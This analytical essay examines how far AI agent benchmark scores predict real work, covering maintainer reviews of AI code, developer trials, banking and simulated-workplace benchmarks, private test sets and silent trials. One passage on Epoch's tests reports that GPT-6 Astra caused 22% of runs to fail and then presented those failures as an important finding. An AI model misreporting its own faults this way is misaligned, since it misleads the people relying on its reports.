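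Four active maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The automatic tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR included the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good code, and found that they had done so for only one of the 27 issues involved.

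Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted in the past. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR used that figure as the standard for the agents:

Adjusted acceptance rate = share of issues with an accepted change / 0.68

An agent whose changes the maintainers accepted for 34% of issues therefore has an adjusted rate of 50%.

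After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that agents passed the tests on roughly 58% of issues, while maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human changes, and METR's standard error doesn't account for this. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would still leave a substantial gap of about 16 to 30 points.

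The study measures *A* in the earlier equation because the agents, tasks and code stayed the same and only the standard of acceptance changed. However, the review differed slightly from a live one. Maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, which made faults harder to find, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient.

Some of the rejected changes had not fixed the reported problem or had broken other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were too long or did not follow the project's standards, which an automatic test can easily miss, as it can a bank's house conventions. The gap was similar when METR counted every change that maintainers considered more than 80% finished, so the faults were not all minor.

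METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally receive comments and revise the code. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. Because the study measured how often a first draft was good enough, it does not show how often an agent could have reached an acceptable result with a maintainer's help.

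Newer models score much higher on the automatic tests. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* gives a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5. It would be a mistake to estimate its acceptance rate by subtracting the 24-point gap from this score, because the gap may have changed. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and if that continued, the gap may have narrowed. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, with acceptance rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

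### How far is working code from finished code?

A change that a maintainer rejects may still be useful if it is easy to fix. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, examined this by having an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large public projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

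Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon on METR's other benchmarks was a good guide to how often its code would work on these real issues. The time horizon was about one hour, so if *b* is 1, the earlier formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 1.3), or 43%, for a task of 1.3 hours, which is close to the observed result.

The agent's pass rate on the developers' tests was a poor guide to how often its code would be ready to use. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and considered none ready. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. With only 15 changes reviewed, finding none ready is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 18%.

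The researchers estimated that each of the four changes that passed would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the original work took. An agent with a success rate of zero could therefore still have saved a developer most of an hour per issue. The estimates are rough, though, and the saving would disappear if the developer needed that long to find out what was wrong.

The August result looks much worse than the March 2026 result, but the two studies used different tasks and standards. The human solutions in the August test changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the March study. The August reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault. The size of *A* depends on how much a finished product has to contain, so neither result would apply to a merger model.

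### Developers working with and without AI

To find out whether imperfect drafts save time, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who do not. METR did this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

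The developers took 19% longer with AI. At the time, the best models could solve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The two results are compatible, because a model can solve half of a set of unfamiliar issues and still slow down an expert who has to write instructions for it and check its code. These developers were insiders, and METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that outsiders might have gained more from the same tools.

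METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025. Its 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers in the table mean that developers were faster with AI.

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
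| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The shift from slower to faster fits the rise in benchmark scores over the same period, but METR considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

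The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the real gain was probably larger than the table shows. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time harder to measure. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

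Records of finished work avoid the recruitment problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined changes that 41 core contributors had made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. By these estimates, the share of the contributors' working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

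All of this code had been accepted into a real project, a standard that benchmark solutions usually don't have to meet. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. The three models' estimates also differed. For a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend suggests that agents have become more useful to these engineers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain any benchmark would have predicted.

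### Customer service and medicine

Two large field studies outside software tested assistants that advise people rather than agents that finish a job alone. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced a tool that suggested replies. Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The tool was trained on past customer conversations, so it gave newcomers some of the knowledge they would otherwise get from an organisation's archive and experienced colleagues.

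*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Korom and colleagues, compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI took part in the study and so had an interest in the outcome.

These results are good reasons to think that AI can improve live work, even with models far weaker than today's. But each study tested only one tool, so the results are not evidence that benchmark scores predict performance in live work. Testing that would have required several tools with different scores.

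A study by Seshadri and colleagues, which Caban summarises, comes closer to testing a benchmark itself. The researchers replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail tasks with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real people on difficult tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones, so a single correction to the overall score would have made some results less accurate. Agents' success rates also varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. The participants were still working through test tasks, so the study did not measure how agents perform in live customer service.

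### The newest models on an employer's own work

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as the staff would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

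Some of the errors would have been easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. As with templates, having the right examples did not ensure that an agent could use them. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart.

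*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general AI capabilities. None met the standard for employees, so high scores on other benchmarks were not enough for even the best current models to take over the tasks in the report.

The results understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because the researchers removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually complete it in one attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task. If an organisation drops each task from its test once an agent can do it reliably, the average score can stay low while agents take over more of the work.

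The standard is also demanding. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that their own projects had once approved, and some first drafts by Epoch's employees would presumably need revision too. Scoring people under the same conditions would show how much of the remaining 35% reflects a gap between agents and people and how much is ordinary editing.

### Do the rankings agree?

A benchmark whose scores are all too high can still identify the better agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that, across eight benchmarks, using only some of the tasks preserved the agents' order better than their absolute scores. This supports using rankings, but only within benchmarks.

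*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) offers the closest comparison between benchmark scores and people's experience. It compares how users' ratings changed when a coding agent switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet with how scores changed on seven benchmarks of similar work. The correlation was moderate and positive. Ratings and scores moved in the same direction for writing tests and for administrative tasks, and agreed less well elsewhere. But with only seven benchmarks, a correlation of less than about 0.75 could be due to chance.

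METR's maintainer review shows that models with nearly equal test scores can differ in ways that matter at work. Sixty of Claude Opus 4's changes passed the tests, as did 61 of GPT-5's, but the maintainers found much more wrong with the quality of GPT-5's code. Opus 4 also had nine more passing changes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet maintainers accepted a barely larger share of its changes. Many of its additional solutions worked but were badly written.

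Larger differences in benchmark scores seem to carry over better. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of the projects in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. Towards AI reports that Fable 5 was also well ahead of Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis' evaluation of professional work.

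The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is less stable. GPT-5.5 scored higher on SkillsBench but lower on the freelance projects. Even Fable 5, which led Artificial Analysis' overall index, did worse than several older models on a banking test. A bank can probably trust a large lead that appears on several benchmarks, but it should not choose between two close competitors based on a single score.

### What banks report

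Banks already use AI widely. *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (Kell, 2026) reports that 90% of Bank of America's staff use its internal assistant and 87% of Citigroup's staff have adopted a tool that summarises and translates documents. Bank of America also uses AI to help investment bankers prepare pitchbooks, the presentations they use to try to win clients. This work is similar to the tasks in BankerToolBench.

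These figures show that people use the tools, but not how good the results are. An employee who opens an assistant once a month may count as a user, and a banker may rewrite most of a pitchbook that AI helped to draft. Bank of America gives one measure of performance. It says its customer-service agent shortened calls by nearly a minute, but this would save much less time if more customers had to call back because their problems weren't solved. The banks chose which figures to publish, and none of these comes with a comparison group.

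Some agents have more independence. In Almazora's (2026) *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, BNY describes "digital employees" with their own logins and human managers who train them and check their work. At UBS, agents can carry out trades and transfers after a financial adviser approves them, but Morgan Stanley does not let agents make portfolio decisions. A KPMG survey found that 51% of banks were piloting agents, which is also evidence more of interest than of success.

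JPMorgan has published a measure of quality, but it comes from testing eight investment agents on about two decades of past market data, not from live work. After adjusting for risk, all eight did better than a standard mix of stocks and bonds, and the best added 0.7 percentage points a year. As with other public data, the underlying models may have learned the outcomes during training.

Even careful records from a bank would be hard to compare with a benchmark, because banks choose suitable tasks for agents and people correct the results. Suppose that agent X would produce an acceptable pitchbook page for 60% of all requests. The bank gives it only the simpler ones, on which it succeeds 80% of the time, and a banker finds and repairs three-quarters of the faulty pages. The share of acceptable pages that reach clients is then:

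0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 95%

The 60% and the 95% are both correct, but they answer different questions. The higher figure also leaves out the banker's time.

Checking can change which agent looks better. If agent Y succeeds on 70% of the simpler requests but its mistakes are easier to spot, a banker might repair 90% of its faulty pages. The final share of acceptable pages would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 97%, slightly higher than for agent X. Agent Y would then look better in the bank's records of finished work, although a benchmark would rank agent X first. To compare these records with benchmark scores, the bank would have to record which requests it gave each agent, how often the first draft was acceptable and how long the repairs took.

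## Can the missing parts be put back without losing reproducibility?

Results from live work are realistic but much harder to compare than benchmark scores, which leave out most of the organisation. Test designers have tried to narrow this gap by building an invented organisation, having a language model simulate the workplace, keeping the test questions secret, or running the test inside a real firm.

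### Projects played out by professionals

APEX-Agents has professionals act out whole projects, which restores the files and messages that build up along the way. Ten of its 33 projects are in banking, 11 in consulting and 12 in law. In one, consultants from an invented firm help a wellness company decide which foreign markets to enter. The finished projects contain 166 files on average, and each is the setting for about 14 or 15 tasks, so the work of building it is spread across them.

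Every agent starts from the same copy of a project, so the test stays repeatable. Vidgen and colleagues also asked experts who had not worked on the tasks to do 96 of them from scratch. Minor problems turned up in 10% of those tasks, and the researchers corrected these problems throughout the benchmark.

Agents can still only read their colleagues' old messages. The same researchers surveyed 227 professionals and found that meetings and other communication took up about 28% of their working time. The agent also gets the same files for every task in a project, regardless of its role or the date. An analyst at a real bank could not open every folder or read emails that had not yet been sent.

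### A simulated bank

Handshake AI, the company behind BankerToolBench, published a second banking benchmark in November 2026. According to Toulon, in *Frontier AI models are struggling*, the agent plays an analyst at an invented bank, with simulated versions of Outlook, Slack, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneNote. A task has several stages:

1. The agent looks for its instructions in a mailbox with an average of more than 1,300 emails.
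2. It builds the financial model.
3. It deals with corrections that arrive during the work, such as a message telling it to disregard 44.50 and use 48.00.
4. It sends the result to the right person before a deadline.

Bankers from firms including Morgan Stanley, UBS and Rothschild based the tasks on their own deals. The tasks take them 15 to 30 hours.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, completed about 11% of the tasks to a passable standard. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra all scored around 70%. These results are compatible because if a task had just six independent requirements and an agent met each of them 70% of the time, it would meet all six only 12% of the time.

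Some of the mistakes were ordinary modelling errors, such as applying 2.5% to a contract price instead of a build cost, or the reverse. In other cases, the agent forgot to attach the workbook or sent it in the wrong email. BankerToolBench cannot detect delivery mistakes like these, because its agents save their work in a folder. The simulated bank therefore tests a part of the job that the earlier benchmark left out.

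The corrections restore some of a senior banker's input, and they are repeatable because the designers can send every agent the same message. Timing is harder to standardise because agents work at different speeds. A correction sent after an hour might reach one agent before it has used the old figure and another after it has finished. Designers can avoid this by sending the message when the agent reaches a certain stage, but real managers don't time their corrections that way.

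The table compares the two Handshake AI benchmarks, using the results that Lau and colleagues reported for the first.

| | BankerToolBench, April 2026 | Simulated bank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Selected files and data tools | Email, chat, shared drive, calendar and notes |
| Time a banker needs | 5 hours on average | 15 to 30 hours |
| Leading models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
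| Stricter results | 2% met every critical criterion; 16% scored above 80 | About 11% passable |
| Partial credit | 58.1 | About 70 |

These figures don't show how the office setting affects agents' performance, because the two tests differ in other ways too. The models in the second test are much newer, which should raise scores, but the tasks take three to six times as long, which should lower them. The two benchmarks may also define a pass differently. So the fall from 16% to 11% doesn't establish that the setting makes the work harder, and the rise from 2% to 11%, or from 58 to 70, doesn't establish that agents now cope better despite it. To isolate the effect of the setting, Handshake AI would have to give the same agents the same modelling tasks twice, once with the instructions and inputs spread through the mailbox and once with everything in a single folder.

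### The same tasks with different files

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind for a pharmaceutical company. A real company donated historical records, which the researchers anonymised and rewrote to create an invented firm called PharmaCo. The files the agent can open depend on the date and job the tester chooses. Two industry experts created tasks from eight events in the company's past, such as an audit after a change of supplier.

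Agents running Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried every task under two conditions. In one, they had all the files the employee could open, which for two of the jobs meant 775 files. In the other, they had a small folder, usually of about nine files, that one of the experts had picked for the task. Everything else stayed the same across the 192 runs.

| | All the employee's files | Expert's folder |
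|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records opened per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

The agents used the evidence about equally well in both conditions, but found it less often among all the employee's files. In that condition, they met 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and 23.2% when they had not. If they had found the evidence as often as they did in the expert's folder, their score would have been:

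0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2% ≈ 78%

This is slightly higher than the actual score with the expert's folder, so the difficulty of finding evidence can account for the whole gap.

The 8.7-point gap is uncertain (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6) because it comes from eight tasks at one company. On one task, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' folders, possibly because the experts had left out records that explained the evidence. Still, the result is a reason to suspect that file selection inflates BankerToolBench's scores, since bankers chose the files for its tasks too.

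Switching from one expert's folder to the other's for the same task also changed the score, by an average of 6.6 points. The folders helped Grok 4.6 about twice as much as they helped Claude Opus 5, which reduced Claude Opus 5's lead from 14.2 points to 7.7. A benchmark with hand-picked files can therefore hide part of one agent's advantage in finding relevant material.

Hua and Lian rebuilt PharmaCo three times and got identical files each time. But the eight-task study cost about $18,000, and nobody at PharmaCo answers questions or changes a file while the agent works.

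### Generated companies and simulated colleagues

Few organisations will donate their records, so many designers generate a company instead. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), a language model expands a short description into a full company and writes its documents, while ordinary code works out the correct outcome of each event. In one example, a laboratory finishes three training runs for AI models and then introduces a rule that staff may compare only runs that used the same data. The code determines which comparisons are valid, and the agent has to work this out from the messages and files.

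*Era by Eon* builds its companies with code instead of a language model, including the transcripts of phone calls. The code also calculates the answers and drops any question with a doubtful answer. It can generate a second company with different customers and contracts, so an agent gains nothing by remembering the answers from the first. The likely drawback is less variety, because the generated records can contain only the kinds of confusion that the programmers thought of.

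Another problem is that simulated colleagues may not behave like people. TheAgentCompany used a language model to play the staff. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compared a language model with human participants in tasks where an agent makes a plan and a human operator knows facts the agent needs. Participants received notes with these facts, answered the agent in their own words, and accepted or rejected its plans. A language model given the same notes and a simple prompt answered differently from the participants.

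Such differences can distort a score. If an operator rejects a plan and mentions the missing fact, the agent can repair the plan without having asked a useful question. The researchers used their recordings of people to build a more realistic operator, CalOp. A simulated vice president would need similar calibration, preferably with recordings of real vice presidents.

Designers can also keep a client's original documents and remove the identifying details. *OR-License* (2026) did this for 31 planning and optimisation problems from ten industrial settings, with reference solutions that the clients had accepted. Several of the 11 models beat the experts on the quality of workable solutions, but none matched them on a measure adjusted for deployment. The agents kept seeking information while developing and checking their solutions, so a benchmark that allows questions only at the start would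 miss part of the work.

### Workplaces played by a language model

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OccuBench*, avoid building most of the workplace. When an agent asks a hospital system which rooms are free, a language model makes up the system's reply. The researchers describe each step as:

(*sₜ₊₁*, *oₜ₊₁*) = *f*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*; *c*)

Here *sₜ* is the current state of the workplace, *aₜ* is the agent's action and *oₜ₊₁* is the reply the agent receives. The function *f* is the language model, and *c* is its instructions, which cover the rules, the available tools and the starting situation. No database stores the state, so the model must track it from the conversation so far.

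This makes new workplaces easy to create. OccuBench has 382 tasks in 100 job scenarios, including customs processing and wildfire evacuation, for which public test environments rarely exist. But an agent's score depends heavily on which model simulates the workplace. Hu and colleagues ran eight agents with three different simulators. The table shows the average score and the scores of three of the agents.

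| Simulator | Average of eight agents (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | GLM-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 63.4 | 74.3 | 66.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.3 | 42.4 | 33.5 | 23.6 |

The first two simulators agreed on the order of 24 of the 28 possible pairs of agents, so they were fairly reliable for ranking. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the average fell by more than half, which Hu and colleagues attribute to simulator errors. In one task, the agent had to authorise the return of a faulty product. GPT-5.2 rejected the request on the grounds that the return period had expired, although its instructions contained no such check.

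Their other two examples are less convincing. In a hospital task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them. But the request was to use a room the agent had just cleared, so the agent was also at fault. In the other case, GPT-5.2 left a suitable specialist off a staff list. In the published record, the agent had asked only for staff at level 3 or above, and the specialist was at level 2. With Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, the agent asked for level 2 or above.

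Some of the difference may also come from how the researchers selected the tasks. They created them with Gemini 3 Flash and dropped any that agents never solved, which gives Gemini 3 Flash an advantage over the other simulators. Both the simulator's mistakes and the choice of tasks can affect an agent's score.

OccuBench is useful for changing one condition at a time. When Hu and colleagues instructed the simulator to leave out some data without warning, the average score of nine agents fell from 67.5% to 53.4%. Visible errors, such as timeouts, lowered it only to 62.6%. This directly measures the effect of one mild kind of poor data. The agent could get the missing data by repeating its request, but an analyst usually can't get a missing contract that way.

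The method is better for testing whether an agent follows a procedure than for testing its work on financial accounts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator generates values instead of looking them up, so they recommend additional tests where exact figures matter. A merger model, for example, needs the same share count at every step. Repeatability also depends on the simulator remaining available, because replacing it with a new model could change every score.

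### Private test sets

A private test protects against memorised answers. Finance Agent, the benchmark of financial research questions, has had private questions from the start. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes the original 537 questions, of which 50 were published, 150 were available to researchers on request and 337 were kept secret. The second version, described in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), has 27 public questions, 450 that companies can license and 450 private ones. Only the private questions count towards the published scores.

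Keeping a test private does not by itself restore anything from the workplace. For example, the questions in Finance Agent still concern public company filings. Including confidential material is a separate choice, which SWE-bench Pro makes by using code from start-ups.

Finance Agent improves on BankerToolBench's treatment of serious mistakes. Some of the checks on each answer are "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails one gets no credit for that question, instead of losing only a few points.

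Outsiders can test other agents on the public questions but cannot check the published results. This matters when a benchmark changes. In version 2, Muse Spark Open ranked third with 61.34%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.59%. In version 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third with 67.85%, while Muse Spark Open scored 60.66% and ranked 28th. The new version may well be better, but outsiders can't check that because they can't read the private questions.

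Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 on November 19 with 69.47%, ahead of Gemini 4 Neon at 68.56%. For benchmarks run three times, Vals AI's *Methodology* bases the margin of error on differences between runs, not between questions. With 450 questions, the choice of questions alone could easily shift a score of 69% by two points. Using the same questions for both agents makes the comparison more precise, but a lead of less than one point is still weak evidence that one is better.

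Private tests also require trust in their owners. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that the owner alone controls access, updates and scoring. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, add that the owner may do business with the companies whose models it ranks, and that its experts may prefer answers from models trained on data those experts helped produce. *IBIB* (2026), a private test by employees of a company that sells AI systems to businesses, admits that readers cannot disprove its results. Owners could reduce these risks by letting independent auditors inspect the tasks and regrade a sample of answers.

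### Tests inside a firm

A firm can test agents on its own records without publishing them. Google did this with Passerine, an agent that repaired bugs using the company's internal tools. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) reports that, with 20 attempts per bug, the agent produced at least one plausible fix for 73% of the bugs reported by automated systems and 25.6% of those reported by people. When researchers inspected the fixes by hand, they found a valid one for 43% of the machine-reported bugs and 17.9% of the human-reported ones.

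These results are old, and a single attempt would have succeeded less often. But the study also compared Google's bugs with those in a popular public benchmark. Google's bugs needed larger fixes in more places in the code, and their reports contained fewer names that could lead an agent to the fault. A company that knows these differences can better judge whether a public score applies to its own work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore recommends that AI developers measure how many tasks a model can solve in their own code as well as on public benchmarks.

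Real records do not always contain the right answer. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) tested a small model that decided which home-care workers to contact about a job. It disagreed with the recorded decisions, which came from a larger model, in 77 of 880 cases. A professional scheduler who did not know which model had made each decision preferred the small model's answer in 48 of those cases, though the study used only one scheduler and another might have disagreed. A test that treated the records as correct would have counted all 77 as mistakes. A bank would face the same problem if it graded agents against old deal models that contained errors.

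A test inside an organisation may also use artificial data. Hokkaido University Hospital built an agent platform that runs within its closed network. In *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), five of the 13 test scenarios used synthetic data, and the platform did not yet read patient records directly.

Many firms also have too few suitable tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) calculates that a 100-task test can reliably detect only differences of at least about 17 percentage points if the two agents' results are treated as independent samples. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,150 tasks. Comparing the agents task by task on the same tasks can reduce this number.

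Firms can share a method without sharing their data. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026) lets an organisation run the same harness on public tasks and on its own private ones, with judge models on its own computers. The private results stay out of public comparisons, and other organisations can repeat the procedure but cannot reproduce those results.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, an agent works on real cases while staff handle them as usual, and nobody acts on its output. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, recommends running one before giving an agent more independence. According to the guide, the trial should reveal missing data, unreliable connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without anyone noticing.

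Hospitals have used the method for AI systems simpler than agents. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long patients would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, the model made predictions for 1,052 admissions. The hospital hid these predictions from clinicians so that treatment would not be affected, and later compared the predictions with the actual lengths of stay.

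Judging is harder when a case has no single right answer. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's choices with clinicians' for 493 past admissions. The model followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians did, but the study did not measure whether its choices would have been better for patients.

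A silent trial also cannot show how people would respond to the agent. That requires a live trial, such as the one in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, which randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Kenyan facilities to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the result was compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or slight harm. So even very good advice in a silent trial would not guarantee better results once staff could see it.

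A bank could run a silent trial on its merger models, but it would have to hide the analysts' drafts from the agent, which might otherwise copy the answer from the shared drive. Letting the agent ask the vice president questions might change how the human team did the work, but preventing it from asking would leave colleagues out of the trial, as BankerToolBench does. The bank could save a copy of the files for each case and test later agents on it, but those agents would again be working in a frozen setting.

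The table compares the four approaches.

| Approach | What it restores | Repeatability | New sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated organisation | Archives, messages, access rules and corrections; sometimes colleagues | High, because every agent gets the same starting copy | Unrealistic records or colleagues; agents may notice the simulation |
| Workplace played by a language model | Procedures and software for jobs that are otherwise hard to test | Moderate, and only while the same simulator is available | Invented facts and rules |
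| Private test set | Protection from memorised answers; workplace material only if the owner includes it | The owner can repeat it, but outsiders cannot | Hidden defects and conflicts of interest |
| Test inside a firm | Real records, tools and standards | The firm can repeat it if it saves the files | Wrong recorded decisions and small samples; staff reactions are missing from silent trials |

### The missing experiment

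None of these tests measures how much each missing element matters in banking. A simulated bank could do so if researchers ran the same tasks with each element present and absent. They would need to vary four things:

- **Data:** the files are either clean or contain contradictions and outdated figures.
- **Templates and archives:** the agent has either no earlier work or the bank's workbooks and old deals.
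- **Colleagues:** the agent either works alone or can ask questions and receive comments.
- **Confidentiality:** the files either contain no secrets or include another client's plans, and revealing them counts as a failure.

Four elements with two versions each make 16 combinations. Measuring the effect of acceptance standards (*A* in the earlier equation) requires no further runs, because bankers can judge the same deliverables that the automatic grader scored.

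Researchers need to test the combinations to measure interactions, *I* in the same equation. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of tasks with neither an archive nor a colleague, 45% with only the archive, 48% with only the colleague and 61% with both. Adding the separate gains of 5 and 8 points to the 40% gives 53%. The other 8 points are an interaction, which an experiment that tested each element only on its own would miss.

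The request must stay the same throughout, so the designers should not move facts from it to a colleague. The graders also should not know which elements the agent had.

With 30 tasks, three agents and three runs per combination, the experiment would need 4,320 runs. At the PharmaCo study's cost of about $26 per run for the agents and the grader, the total would be roughly $112,000. Long banking tasks would probably cost more, and building the bank would add to the total.

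The PharmaCo study had a margin of error of about seven points with eight tasks. If banking tasks varied about as much, 30 tasks would reduce the margin to about four points for the effect of a single element and about twice that for an interaction between two elements. So the experiment could detect a gain like the 14 points that written skills added on finance tasks in SkillsBench, but it might miss the 8-point interaction in the example.

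Human results would show whether a weakness is specific to agents. A banker cannot do the same task 16 times without remembering it, so researchers would need different people for each version. They could limit the human part to two versions, one with none of the bank's support and one with all of it, and recruit both insiders and outsiders. One attempt per task for each group and version makes 120 attempts. At five hours each and the $120 an hour that Hua and Lian paid their experts, these would cost $72,000.

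Finding insiders is difficult because nobody has worked at an invented bank. Researchers could employ people there for a few weeks before the test, though this would not match years of experience. They could also rebuild a real firm from donated records, as Hua and Lian did, and recruit its former employees. Those employees would still know the firm's habits if the researchers changed the names and figures.

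If insiders gained much more from the bank's support than outsiders and agents did, familiarity with the bank would be the likely reason, and agents might improve by working in one place for longer. If outsiders gained as much as insiders while agents gained little, the agents would be struggling to use the support itself. A bank could run a smaller version of the test on its own files by varying only templates and colleagues, which takes four combinations instead of 16.
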